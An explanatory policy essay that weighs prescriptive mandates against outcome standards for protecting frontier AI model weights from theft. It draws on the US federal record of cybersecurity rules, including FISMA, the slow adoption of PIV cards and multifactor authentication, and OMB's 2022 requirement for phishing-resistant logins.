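# Prescriptive Mandates and Outcome Standards for Securing Frontier AI Systems

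## Model weights, federal cybersecurity rules and the question that joins them

A government can require an organisation to protect its computers through a prescriptive mandate or an outcome standard. A prescriptive mandate specifies the control, technology or step that the organisation must use. An outcome standard specifies the result and leaves the method to the organisation. Regulators of nuclear plants, chemical sites and electricity grids have long faced this choice. Governments now face it for artificial intelligence (AI) as they decide how to make frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable current models, guard those models against theft and tampering.

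Two rules about logging in show the difference. "Every employee must log in with a hardware key" requires a specific safeguard. An inspector can check compliance by counting keys, but a company that hands out the keys has complied even if intruders get in some other way. "An outsider who has tricked an employee out of a password must not be able to reach the company's systems" requires a result. The company may use any method that works, but someone then has to check whether the result holds, perhaps by attempting the break-in. Many real rules mix the two forms, or require a risk assessment and a plan without specifying what the plan must contain.

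The United States has applied cybersecurity rules to its own agencies for more than twenty years, and much of the record is public. How useful that record is for writing rules for AI developers depends partly on what the developers have to protect.

### What model weights are and who might steal them

A trained AI model is stored mostly as a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, focuses on weights because producing them takes all of a model's expensive inputs: computing power, data and improvements in algorithms. Anyone who copies the weights gets the result without paying for those inputs. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both leading models of their day.

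The thief still needs computers to run the model, but running a model costs very little compared with training one. RAND put the price at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or roughly 750 words. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the arrangement of calculations that use the weights, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

Someone who steals a model gets its dangerous capabilities as well as its value. While customers use a model on the developer's servers, the developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. These controls don't work on a thief with a private copy, and the developer cannot recall the file. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* says a theft could lead to faster cyberattacks and novel pandemics. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* says the greatest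 risk is from models that companies run internally and have not yet released, since these are the most advanced. According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by early 2024. The cases it cited involved Meta and the French company Mistral.

Weights are also easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many colleagues need to know it. Training data often comes from public sources. Weights fill terabytes, so a bulk copy is easier to notice, and most staff can use the model through an interface without access to the weights themselves. RAND saw the main obstacle as commercial, because a model that serves customers has to stay online, which limits how far its developer can isolate it.

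Securing a model's weights does not stop rivals from copying its capabilities through *distillation*, in which they send the model large numbers of queries and train their own model on the answers. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported a warning from three US security agencies that China-based AI companies were doing this to American frontier models. An intruder who can change the weights could also degrade a model or alter its behaviour while the developer goes on selling it. RAND excluded such tampering from its study, so a rule that borrows RAND's benchmarks would need additions to cover it.

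RAND sorts possible attackers into five classes by skill and resources, from amateurs to the intelligence services of the most capable states. In September 2026 CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* described how researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI. Getting into a company's systems falls far short of stealing its weights, but the case shows that an intruder doesn't need a state's budget. States are still harder to defend against. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, quoted the head of the intelligence firm Strider as saying that foreign spies now target large technology companies much as they target countries.

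### Why a developer may protect its model too little

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) gives a fair account of the case for the government leaving security to developers. The argument is that theft of a developer's most valuable asset would hurt its business and reputation, the leading developers have money and expertise, and several have published frameworks promising stronger security as their models grow more capable.

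The reply is that the developer bears only part of the loss from a theft. It loses customers and some of its lead over rivals, but if the thief uses the model to attack hospitals or banks, that harm falls on other people, and the developer does not pay for most of it. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point. If a theft would cost the developer $2 billion, the safeguard saves it an average of $20 million a year, so the company has no financial reason to buy it. If the same theft would do a further $10 billion of harm to outsiders, the average saving to everyone is $120 million a year, more than twice the safeguard's price. In general, a developer that considers only its own interest buys safeguards that cost less than Δp × L(own), where Δp is the fall in the probability of theft and L is the loss. Society gains from any that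 cost less than Δp × (L(own) + L(others)). The developer therefore underinvests by not buying safeguards whose cost falls between those two limits.

Competition may widen the gap. Mitch and colleagues point out that security work can slow a company down, and that a developer has less reason to pay for it when it believes its rivals are not doing so. They cite former employees of frontier companies who said this pressure led to a lax approach to safety and security. The published frameworks do not solve this problem, because they are not legally binding and differ in their thresholds and promised controls.

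Recent reporting suggests that protection falls short of the threat. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* story on the two companies in December. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, added that unnamed sources placed both companies at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal groups but not capable states. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Yet Anthropic's August risk report had said that state attackers with novel chains of software flaws were out of scope for its current safeguards, and that no frontier developer met that standard of protection. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought that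 the companies' spending on security did not match what they say about risk, and that the government should require more of them.

A company could spend generously on security and still lose to a state, so a shortfall against states does not prove underinvestment. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, thinks weights specifically are worth defending. He grants that the pessimists have a reasonable case, since an attacker has many ways in and needs to succeed only once, and Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, reportedly cost around a billion dollars. The forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that the highest level of protection could take five years of research and development. If that is roughly right, part of the problem is that nobody yet knows how to provide that protection. A legal duty would not by itself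 supply the knowledge, but government help might, for example through intelligence about attackers, test break-ins by government teams or staff vetting.

Strict mandates may favour large companies over small ones, and they may slow American developers while competitors in China face no similar rules. Mitch and colleagues conclude that the choice depends heavily on how dangerous one expects frontier models to become, and there is little history of security failures at AI companies to judge from.

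### Who makes and checks federal cybersecurity rules

Congress set rules for the federal government's own computers in the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002, which it replaced in 2014 with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act. Both are known as FISMA. The current act, part of the U.S. Code's *Public Printing and Documents* (2024), makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its information in proportion to the risk and for complying with the standards and directives that other bodies issue. Its statement of purposes contains a tension between naming safeguards and leaving room for choice, since it provides for minimum controls but lets each agency select particular hardware and software.

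Three bodies set the detailed requirements. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, oversees agencies' security policies under the U.S. Code's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary* and issues instructions as memoranda. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, issues binding operational directives. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* section for the act calls such a directive "a compulsory direction to an agency" to protect federal systems against a known or suspected threat, vulnerability or risk. OMB can revise or repeal a directive that departs from its policies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, develops the technical standards, and CISA's directives must not conflict with them.

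These powers often work together. In fiscal year 2020, an OMB memorandum and a CISA directive required agencies to invite reports of security flaws from the public and review them. During the following year, agencies published policies that authorised good-faith testing and told outside researchers how to report flaws.

Presidents add further requirements through executive orders. An order of May 2021 gave agency heads 60 days to draw up plans for *zero trust*, a design in which every request is checked, even if it comes from inside the network. The most recent, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), required CISA to issue binding directives within 30 days to strengthen the defence of civilian agencies' systems. Eight days later CISA (2026) issued one that requires agencies to fix high-risk software flaws quickly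 and lets them defer the rest.

Inspectors general, who work inside agencies but independently of their management, take part in the yearly evaluations that FISMA requires. OMB combines their findings with figures from the agencies' chief information officers and the Department of Homeland Security, and reports to Congress. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, chooses narrower subjects and can recommend changes but not order them. In *Cybersecurity* (2026), for instance, GAO examined how selected agencies protect data held in commercial cloud services. It found that some did not fully monitor their security controls and that some had not documented how they would respond to an incident.

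All of these rules are directed at the government itself. CISA said that an earlier directive on cloud services applied only to federal civilian agencies, though it urged everyone else to follow it. Military, intelligence and other national security systems come under separate arrangements. The rules affect suppliers indirectly. The law firm Wiley explained in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that the June directive does not apply to contractors, but that CISA had told agencies to review their contracts with companies that support or operate their systems.

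An AI developer is therefore in the same position as any other supplier. If it sells a service to an agency, the contract may impose federal security requirements on that service. FISMA extends to systems that a contractor runs on an agency's behalf, which would not normally include the computing cluster where the company trains its next commercial model. These requirements do not apply to a developer that sells nothing to the government. Executive Order 14409 did not change this. Its framework for frontier developers is voluntary, and the order states that its provisions on frontier models do not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

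### Obeying a rule and being harder to attack

An agency complies with a rule when it does what the rule requires, and the rule is effective if it makes successful attacks rarer or less damaging. An agency can comply with a useless rule or ignore a good one, so evidence about compliance is weak evidence about effectiveness. FISMA also distinguishes the two. It requires OMB to report to Congress each year on the effectiveness of agencies' security, and lists compliance with standards as one item in that report.

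For fiscal year 2021, OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report to Congress* recorded improvements in "cyber hygiene", the routine upkeep measured by agencies' scores, but also 32,543 security incidents, 6% more than the year before. Seven were major, and several of those stemmed from the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders compromised a supplier's software. These figures don't prove that better scores failed to improve security. The count covers only the incidents that agencies noticed and reported, so either better monitoring or more attacks can raise it, and nobody can observe how many break-ins the same agencies would have suffered with worse hygiene.

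Hands-on inspection gives a somewhat better view. CISA assessed 46 sets of systems that the government classes as high-value and made 263 findings, nearly six per assessment. The weaknesses included basic ones, such as poor patching and insecure default settings, and their rate and kinds were comparable to the previous year's. Scores rose even though the findings were comparable, which is a reason to doubt the scores, but a modest one, because CISA changed its method that year and the pandemic cut the number of assessments by 24%.

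OMB also wrote that the 2021 executive order had improved agencies' security, citing their adoption of zero trust and phishing-resistant logins. Adoption is evidence that agencies complied, but it is evidence of effectiveness only if a source other than their progress reports shows that these practices stop attacks.

Security is harder to measure for model weights. A federal agency reports enough incidents to count, whereas a frontier developer might suffer one decisive theft or none, and might not notice a theft. Under an outcome standard, a developer that keeps out the named class of attacker has obeyed the rule and is secure against that class. But an inspector has to establish, before any attack takes place, that one by a foreign intelligence service would fail.

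## Four ways to write a security requirement, and what each needs to work

An inspector's job is easier or harder depending on how the government writes the rule. In *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2019), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, classifies rules by two distinctions. A rule can command means (actions to take or avoid) or ends (outcomes to achieve or avoid). It can also be "micro", aimed at one contributor to a problem, or "macro", aimed at the whole problem.

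Jason Healey, a Columbia University scholar who had worked on cybersecurity at the White House, applied this scheme to computer security in *Which Cyber Regulations Fit Which Sectors?* (2023). The table below pairs safety examples from the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, written by a committee that included Coglianese, with examples Healey's group gave in Columbia SIPA's *Comments on Cyber Regulatory Harmonization* (2023).

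| Kind of rule | Safety example | Cybersecurity example |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive mandate (specific means) | Install a particular type of valve | Report an incident within 24 hours of identifying it |
| Outcome standard (specific ends) | Keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a set level | Resume business within two hours of a disruption |
| Management-based rule (general means) | Analyse risks and run a safety programme | Have a plan for managing cyber risk that the board approves |
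| General duty (general ends) | Keep the workplace free of recognised hazards | Deal with incidents in a timely manner |

A management-based rule requires a company to do a risk assessment and write a plan, but lets the company decide which safeguards the plan will contain. Healey calls general duties "principles-based" rules.

Healey uses "micro" and "macro" to mean roughly "detailed" and "vague", which is looser than the National Academies' usage. The Academies' example of a macro rule is the fuel economy standard, which sets an exact average fuel economy for all the cars a carmaker sells. A rule requiring that criminal groups be unable to copy a developer's weights would be similar. It addresses the whole problem of theft by such groups but is specific enough to test, so it belongs with the outcome standards.

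### Two rules about patching

Healey compares two requirements for installing patches, which fix flaws in software. The US Defense Department told its contractors to correct flaws "in a timely manner". A directive for pipeline operators, since replaced, gave them 15 days to patch any flaw that was rated critical and listed in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers had already exploited. They had 30 days to install every other patch.

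An inspector can check the pipeline rule by comparing the date a patch became available with the date the operator installed it. If a listed critical patch took 16 days, the operator indisputably broke the rule. Under the Defense Department's wording, a contractor might patch a flaw in a month, believe it had complied, and be punished because the inspector had expected a week. The department has since retracted that wording, according to *New Innovations for Agility in Cyber Regulation and Compliance* (Healey, 2026).

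The deadlines depend on someone outside the company deciding that a flaw is critical, without knowing what other defences the company has. Attackers exploit only a small fraction of flaws, so a company that meets every deadline may have no staff left for more serious risks.

Healey argued in 2023 that this rule was one of the most performance-based cyber regulations ever written because its results were specific and measurable, though people usually call such rules prescriptive. But his group's table classifies a similar order, to patch all known exploited flaws on public-facing systems, as a regulation of means. By 2026 he was describing the 15-day deadline that way too.

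The later description seems right. Installing a patch should make attacks less likely to succeed, but the two dates measure only the installation. Compliance with the rule is easy to measure because the rule is prescriptive. A regulator can usually find out whether a company took a specified action, but much less often whether the action worked.

### What it takes to measure an outcome

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had issued the pipeline deadlines after a ransomware attack in May 2021 led Colonial Pipeline to shut down its 5,500-mile system for nearly a week. Operators objected, and TSA (2022) announced a looser version that it described as "performance-based – rather than prescriptive". In *Cybersecurity Regulation*, Jim Dempsey (2022), a law lecturer at Berkeley, replied that the new directive was mostly management-based. For example, it required operators to have a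 strategy for reducing the risk from unpatched systems but didn't specify by how much. In his view, a rule is performance-based only if the regulator can specify, measure and enforce the performance.

Dempsey's model of a real outcome standard is the US rule for child-resistant medicine caps. In a test of 200 children aged 42 to 51 months, 85% must fail to open the cap within five minutes, and 80% must fail within ten. The rule has 13 pages on the test and none on how to design the cap. It also sets an acceptable failure rate. Dempsey observes that nobody seems ready to issue a binding rule to "prevent unauthorized access by 85 percent of attackers". Cybersecurity rules instead require "reasonable" protection, which can't be measured.

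The cap test would be hard to copy even if a regulator were willing to pick a number. The 200 children are a fair sample of those who will later find the bottle. Attackers, unlike children, study defences in advance, share techniques and change their methods when defences improve. A hired team that tries to break in provides useful evidence, but only about the methods it knows and what it can do in the time it has. Dempsey (2023), in *Enforcement of Cybersecurity Regulations*, compares the problem to fire codes, under which officials must predict how a building will perform in a fire. A company can appear to have met a goal such as stopping automated attacks on its logins until one succeeds.

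Outcome standards have other weaknesses even when outcomes can be measured. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), Coglianese calls their supposed superiority "largely theoretical". Volkswagen evaded a US emissions standard for seven years. Companies can also meet the stated goal in a way that undermines another goal the regulator forgot to include. In one of his examples, the original standard for medicine caps covered only child resistance, and manufacturers met it with containers that adults struggled to open. Many adults then left the bottles open, which raised the risk of poisoning. Regulators took years to add a requirement that adults be able to open the containers.

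Healey's table lists eleven cybersecurity requirements under specific means and only one under specific ends. The table gives examples rather than a full count, but Healey says outcome standards are rare in the field. The one he lists is *Sound Practices to Strengthen the Resilience of the U.S. Financial System* (2003), which the Federal Reserve, OCC and SEC issued to prepare for disruptions on the scale of the September 11 attacks. Organisations that clear and settle financial transactions were to be able to resume work on the day of a disruption, with an overall goal of doing so within two hours. A Federal Reserve letter gave core organisations until the end of 2004 and called for regular recovery tests, including joint ones.

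Even this rule was less strict than its reputation suggests, since two hours was a goal and the agencies said only that they "expect" firms to adopt the practices. A similar letter in 2020 let each firm's board set the firm's tolerance for disruption. The rule also concerns recovery, which a firm can rehearse and time. An AI developer cannot recover stolen weights, so the clearest outcome standard in cybersecurity has no equivalent for model theft.

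Healey has become more hopeful about measurement. Netflix deliberately takes parts of its own systems offline at random, and a company that does this could show a regulator that it had survived ten outages that day. Continuous test attacks might provide similar evidence about break-ins, though he accepts that most companies could not yet run them.

He also points to the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which required a 90% cut in car emissions before the technology to achieve it existed. The catalytic converter followed in 1975. That precedent is attractive for AI developers because nobody yet knows how to protect weights against the most capable states. But regulators could measure exhaust emissions, and they have no comparable way to measure resistance to a foreign intelligence service.

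### Leaky buildings in New Zealand

New Zealand adopted outcome regulation for buildings, where failures can take years to appear. It replaced its prescriptive building code with a performance-based one on 1 January 1993, according to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*. The government wanted more innovation and efficiency, and builders could now choose cheaper or newer methods if the building met the code's objectives.

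In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2004), Peter May, a political scientist at the University of Washington, examined what went wrong. From the mid-1990s, water began getting into houses and apartment blocks, especially those with certain cladding panels or synthetic stucco. Reports suggested that up to 18,000 homes might be affected. Zuccollo and Hensen, in *Weathertight buildings* (2012), cite a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate of the financial liability of NZ$11.3 billion.

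The code gave too little detail about keeping out moisture, and the law did not require inspections during construction. Local councils and private certifiers had to judge whether an unfamiliar wall system would work but lacked the ability to do it, and many certifiers were poorly trained. Developers could build where the council was lenient, and could seek approval from either the council or a private certifier. May describes the result as a race to the bottom.

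May does not think the outcome standard caused the leaks. Similar cladding failed in Vancouver and parts of the United States, where the codes were more prescriptive. Vancouver suspended use of the cladding until Canada updated its code, and American code-writers revised their requirements. May concludes that New Zealand would probably have had leaks under its old code too, but that someone would very likely have dealt with them before they became a crisis. Two official inquiries criticised how the system worked but still endorsed the performance-based approach.

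An outcome standard needs an inspector who can judge a new method before it fails, and whom the builder cannot replace with a more lenient one. A regulator would need the same skill and independence from anyone who approved an AI developer's new design for isolating its weights.

### Matching the rule to the problem

Coglianese summarises the choice in a formula:

Performance = Regulation (Design, Structure) × Context (Problem, Industry, Regulator)

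Nobody can put numbers into the formula, but it multiplies its terms because a well-written rule achieves little if the regulator cannot enforce it.

Prescriptive mandates work best against a well-understood risk that is common to many similar firms and has a remedy that will stay useful. Healey suggests the water industry as a suitable case, since its suppliers resemble one another and change slowly. The main danger is that the government requires the wrong remedy, or one that goes out of date.

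Outcome standards also suit similar, stable firms, and they work only if the regulator can measure the result. Coglianese points out that freedom to choose a method is useless if only one method can currently achieve the result.

Management-based rules are useful when firms differ and their risks are hard for outsiders to assess. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, describe the approach as directing organisations to plan towards public goals while leaving them flexibility in how they meet those goals. For these rules to work, firms must be able to analyse their own risks, and inspectors must be able to tell a serious plan from a token one. The National Academies warn that regulators may lack this expertise and that small firms may have to hire people who have it.

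The evidence from food safety on how well this works is mixed. The United States made meat and poultry plants identify the points where contamination could enter and control them. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) cites research that found fewer foodborne illnesses after regulators adopted such planning requirements. But May reports that many inspectors lacked the microbiology training to assess the plans. One ConAgra plant had repeated problems for well over a year before the company recalled 19 million pounds of meat linked to an *E. coli* outbreak.

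General duties require the most from both firms and the government. Firms have to translate a broad goal into particular safeguards, and the government has to supervise them closely and penalize failure. Healey thinks finance is a good candidate because its security teams are experienced and its regulators already supervise it closely. Penalties after an incident are a weak deterrent if a firm doesn't expect one to happen, or if bankruptcy would limit what it pays. The National Academies say such penalties may be unacceptable as the only control on catastrophic harms. The theft of a dangerous model could cause harm of this kind.

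Coglianese and Crum favour management-based rules for AI because its uses and harms vary too much and change too quickly for fixed requirements. They also accept specific rules where a risk and its remedy are clear. Their examples of harm range from self-driving cars to hiring software. Protecting model weights is a narrower task that few companies face, so the argument from variety is weaker there, though the argument from rapid change still applies.

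Dempsey would also combine the forms, as regulators do for the physical safety of pipelines. All steel pipes can corrode, and engineers know how to prevent it, so the US regulator requires a particular technique that uses a low-voltage current. Pipes can also burst under pressure. Many combinations of steel and wall thickness will prevent that, so the regulator gives operators a formula for the maximum safe pressure and lets them choose the materials. The risk that a farmer's plough or a digger will hit a pipe depends on the pipe's surroundings, so each operator must write and carry out its own prevention programme.

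A hybrid rule for computers could work the same way. Dempsey approves of some specific technical requirements, such as locking an account after five or fewer failed logins, because the attack and the remedy are both familiar. For a company's wider defences, which depend on its own systems, he would require a risk assessment and a plan.

### The case against any mandate

The Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, argues that traditional regulation is the wrong tool for cybersecurity, even when it is well written. It says that threats change faster than rules and that a company that has met the minimum has little incentive to do more. The group's main evidence is a comparison of 13 industries by the research firm ESI ThoughtLab. Healthcare, which has had federal security rules for many years, ranked 11th on losses from cyberattacks relative to revenue and last on plans to increase security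 spending. Finance, also heavily regulated, ranked in the middle on losses. Lightly regulated industries such as technology and manufacturing often did better on several measures.

Compliance also takes up the time of people who could be improving security. Healey reports that financial firms told the White House in 2023 that their senior security staff spent between 30% and more than 50% of their time on compliance. Cilluffo (2026), in an article for the US Chamber of Commerce, complains that different federal agencies ask companies the same questions on different forms.

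The comparison between industries is weak evidence about what the rules did. Hospitals may attract more attacks than factories, and they might have suffered even more without the rules. Governments also tend to regulate industries whose failures would do the most harm, so a regulated industry may have started with a harder problem.

The health rules were also mainly management-based. The legal scholar David Thaw explains in *A Flexible Approach to Cybersecurity Regulation* (The Regulatory Review) that regulators set broad goals and each organisation wrote its own plan to meet them. He says that without enforcement of specific requirements, organisations underfunded their plans or never developed them. Healthcare's poor results may therefore reflect weak enforcement of planning duties, and are weak evidence of how a named safeguard or an outcome standard would have performed.

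Thaw compared these planning duties with state laws that make organisations disclose data breaches. He found that the two together prevented more reportable breaches than either did alone. This is some evidence that mandates can help, although it covers only reportable breaches. His interviews also support part of the Alliance's complaint. One security chief was told to encrypt every laptop but got no extra resources to do it.

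The complaints about cost are a good reason to merge duplicate rules and drop useless ones, but companies still don't pay for most of the harm their failures cause others, which was the original reason for regulating. Healey's group, which wants agencies to harmonise their rules and keep compliance costs down, still says regulation is needed because "markets have failed to deliver security". The Alliance is right that firms may stop at the minimum, but a minimum still improves security at firms that would otherwise have done less.

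### What "risk-based" usually means

Since 1993, presidents have told US regulators to specify performance objectives instead of methods where feasible. In cybersecurity, agencies have mostly responded with management-based rules, often labeled "performance-based" or "risk-based". Dempsey finds the same elements in the NIST framework for critical infrastructure and in the Federal Trade Commission's settlements with companies: an inventory of systems, a risk assessment, an access policy and a plan for incidents. FISMA follows this pattern too, but also requires a set of minimum controls.

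An auditor can confirm that an agency has each of these documents without establishing that staff follow them or that they stop anyone. The National Academies warn that a required management programme need not lead to a demonstrable improvement in safety. "Risk-based" means that the organisation considered its risks when it chose its safeguards, not that anyone set a limit on the remaining risk and checked that the organisation stayed within it.

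The distinction between requiring a plan and requiring an outcome affects what anyone can learn from the federal record. If a risk-based programme disappoints, that is evidence against required planning or the way officials enforced it, but it does not show whether an outcome standard would have done better. Federal agencies have long experience with named safeguards and required plans, but cybersecurity regulators have hardly ever set a measurable security outcome and held anyone to it.

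## Mandating one technology: strong authentication in federal agencies

One of the oldest federal rules to require a specific safeguard is Homeland Security Presidential Directive 12 (HSPD-12), which President George W. Bush signed in August 2004. It called for one secure form of identification that federal employees and contractors would use to enter buildings and log in to computers. NIST published the technical standard the following year. The resulting Personal Identity Verification (PIV) card has a chip and needs its owner's PIN to log in. Ten years after the directive, only 41% of user accounts at the large civilian agencies required a login of this strength.

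The card is a form of multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires at least two kinds of proof, such as something the user knows and something the user has. Federal documents often call MFA "strong authentication." Some forms of MFA are much easier to defeat than others, and federal rules have not always distinguished between them.

### How a key defeats a fake website

Suppose an attacker emails an agency employee a link to a copy of the agency's login page at a slightly different web address. The employee types in a password. The attacker's computer immediately enters it on the real page, and the real site texts a six-digit code to the employee's phone. The employee is expecting a code and types it into the fake page, and the attacker's computer passes it on too. The real site has received a correct password and code, so it lets the attacker in.

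A push prompt, which asks the employee to tap "approve" on a phone, fails in the same way, because the attacker's login attempt triggers the prompt when the employee expects one. According to OMB's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022), attackers can fully automate this kind of phishing and run it cheaply on a large scale. Some attackers who already have a password skip the fake page and send prompts repeatedly until the employee gives in.

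A hardware security key does not depend on the employee spotting the fake. Many keys follow a set of standards called FIDO (Fast IDentity Online). When the employee registers one with a website, the device creates two linked numbers. The private key stays on the device. The website stores the public key, which can check a signature but cannot make one. The device also records which web address the pair belongs to. A login then works like this:

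1. The website sends a new random number, called a challenge.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the device, along with the address of the site it is actually connected to.
3. If the device holds a private key for that address, and the user touches it to confirm, it signs the address and the challenge together.
4. The website checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the address and challenge are its own.

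In short, signature = Sign(private key, address + challenge).

On a fake page, the browser supplies the fake address at step 2. The device has no private key for that address, so it signs nothing. The attacker can relay the real site's challenge, but the browser will still attach the fake address, and the real site would reject any signature that included that address. The employee never sees the private key, so they cannot type it in anywhere. CISA's *USDA Stops Credential Phishing with FIDO Authentication* points out that the account stays safe even if a convincing scheme gets staff to do what the attacker asks.

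A PIV card gets the same result by a different method. When an employee uses it to log in to a website, the card signs a record of that encrypted connection, including the site's identity. If the employee connects to a fake site, the attacker can't use the signature to log in to the real one, because that is a separate connection.

Both methods protect only the login. Malicious software on a laptop can take over a session after the user has logged in, and an intruder who exploits a software flaw may not need to log in at all.

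### Ten years of low use

Agencies had published quarterly figures on their progress since 2011. OMB's *Annual Report to Congress* (2015) put overall use of strong authentication at 72% for fiscal year 2014, just short of the 75% target. But the Defense Department, which is very large, had reached 87% and raised the average. Without it, the figure was 41%. The Departments of State, Labor, and Housing and Urban Development were at zero, as were the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration. Sixteen agencies let most of their ordinary users log in with only a password.

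Eighteen agencies did not require the card for most of their privileged users, the administrators who can change systems and other people's access. A high agency-wide average could hide this. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, ranked first in the 2014 table at 95%, but none of its privileged users were using the card that year, according to a breakdown in OMB's *Annual Report to Congress* (2016).

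Faster progress was possible. In the same year, the Commerce Department went from 30% to 88%, and the Environmental Protection Agency went from zero to 69%.

### A breach and a 30-day sprint

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps records on federal employees and on people who have applied for security clearances. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers had broken in. The hacks put the personal data of more than 22 million Americans at risk, according to Reuters' *White House* (2015). The hackers used login details stolen from a contractor, KeyPoint Government Solutions. Federal Times named the lack of two-factor authentication as one of the main reasons the hackers got usable information.

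OPM had been at 1% in OMB's 2014 table. Its inspector general's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* found that the agency did not require MFA for access to its systems, although an OMB memorandum required it to. Yet OMB's later breakdown puts OPM's privileged users at 100% for that year. Both findings could be right, because OMB counted accounts on the agency's network, while the auditors examined the systems people reach through it. If so, an agency could score 100% for its administrators and still protect important databases with only a password.

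Tony Scott, the federal chief information officer, began a 30-day "cybersecurity sprint" on June 12, 2015 (OMB, 2015). He told agencies to look for traces of known attackers, patch critical flaws, tighten control of privileged accounts and adopt MFA faster. He published the results on July 31 in the White House's *Strengthening & Enhancing Federal Cybersecurity for the 21st Century*. The table covers the large civilian agencies and combines his figures with those from OMB's annual reports.

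| Date | All users | Privileged users |
|---|---|---|
| End of fiscal 2014 | 41% | 25% |
| Last report before the sprint | 42% | 33% |
| July 2015 | 72% | nearly 75% |
| November 2015 | 81% | 81% |

The sprint probably didn't cause the whole increase. FCW's *After the cyber sprint* (2015) dated the earlier figures to April, so some of the rise may have come before June. Still, agencies gained more in those few months than the previous decade of slow adoption would have suggested. In seven of them, including the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs, the share of privileged users using strong authentication rose from 0% to 100% within a year.

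Fourteen agencies met the sprint's target of strong authentication for 75% of all users, according to Defense Daily's *OMB Releases Cyber Sprint Results*. CIO Dive reported that NASA and the Labor Department missed the target but improved, while the Education Department's rate fell. By November, the share of privileged users with strong authentication had dropped from 84% to 27% at Education and from 25% to 7% at the Energy Department. During the sprint, OMB had narrowed its definition to accept only the highest level of assurance, delivered through the PIV card, which may explain some of these drops. At the State Department, all administrators used the card, but only 38% of ordinary users did.

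After that, progress slowed. According to ExecutiveGov, a later annual report found that 81% of government users used the card, no higher than the civilian figure from November 2015. Congress had also required MFA in the Federal Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2015. Years later, two members of Congress complained in a letter to CISA, released by the Office of Rep. Yvette D. Clarke, that some agencies had still not complied.

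### The 180-day deadline

Executive Order 14028, issued in May 2021 after the SolarWinds attack, gave agencies 180 days, until November, to adopt MFA and encrypt their data or explain in writing why they could not. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, later told Clarke and her colleague Ritchie Torres that "only 13 Federal agencies and one CFO agency" had reported meeting the MFA requirement. The CFO agencies are the 24 largest, and nearly all of them had missed the deadline.

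Easterly expected almost every agency that could adopt MFA to do so by mid-March 2022. Torres asked about this at a hearing that May (House Homeland Security Committee, *Securing the DotGov*, 2022). Eric Goldstein of CISA replied that every agency with the capacity had done so "in almost all cases". Torres asked twice for a number, but Goldstein did not have one. His answer is difficult to check because an agency with old equipment can be classed as lacking the capacity and excluded from the count.

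The order had another weakness. It asked for MFA without saying what kind, so an agency could comply by texting codes to its staff.

### What the 2022 memorandum required

OMB closed that gap in January 2022 with memorandum M-22-09, the Federal Zero Trust Strategy. It gave agencies until September 30, 2024, the end of the fiscal year, to meet goals that included several on logins. Staff, contractors and partners had to use a phishing-resistant method, and agencies had to stop supporting texted codes, phone calls, one-time codes and push prompts for their routine access. The ban matters because an attacker can get around a security key if the login page still offers a texted code.

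Agencies also had to enforce MFA when people opened each application, instead of only when they joined the network. This addressed the kind of gap OPM's auditors had found. Public websites that supported MFA had to offer a phishing-resistant method within a year, but members of the public did not have to use it, because some lack up-to-date devices.

The memorandum left agencies some choices. They could use PIV cards or other phishing-resistant methods, such as FIDO keys. They also had to decide how to restore access for people who had lost a card or key. OMB warned that attackers could exploit this recovery process to bypass the normal login, and suggested checks such as a live video call or an in-person visit, without requiring any particular one. For old systems that were hard to modernise, OMB accepted, as a temporary measure, tools that issue short-lived passwords to administrators.

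OMB also gave agencies a year to remove two older password rules that many had imposed, which required special characters and regular changes. It said both rules had long been known to produce weaker passwords in real use. An agency that enforced them strictly would therefore have made its accounts easier to break into while complying with its own policy.

The login rule is best seen as a prescriptive mandate that names a class of products, although OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report Fiscal Year 2022* describes the strategy as "outcome-focused". The memorandum specifies a property that the technology must have, which leaves agencies more choice than naming a single card would, but they still have to install something to comply, as with the pipeline patching deadlines. One advantage over a list of approved devices is that a tester can set up a fake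 login page and see whether a new method resists it.

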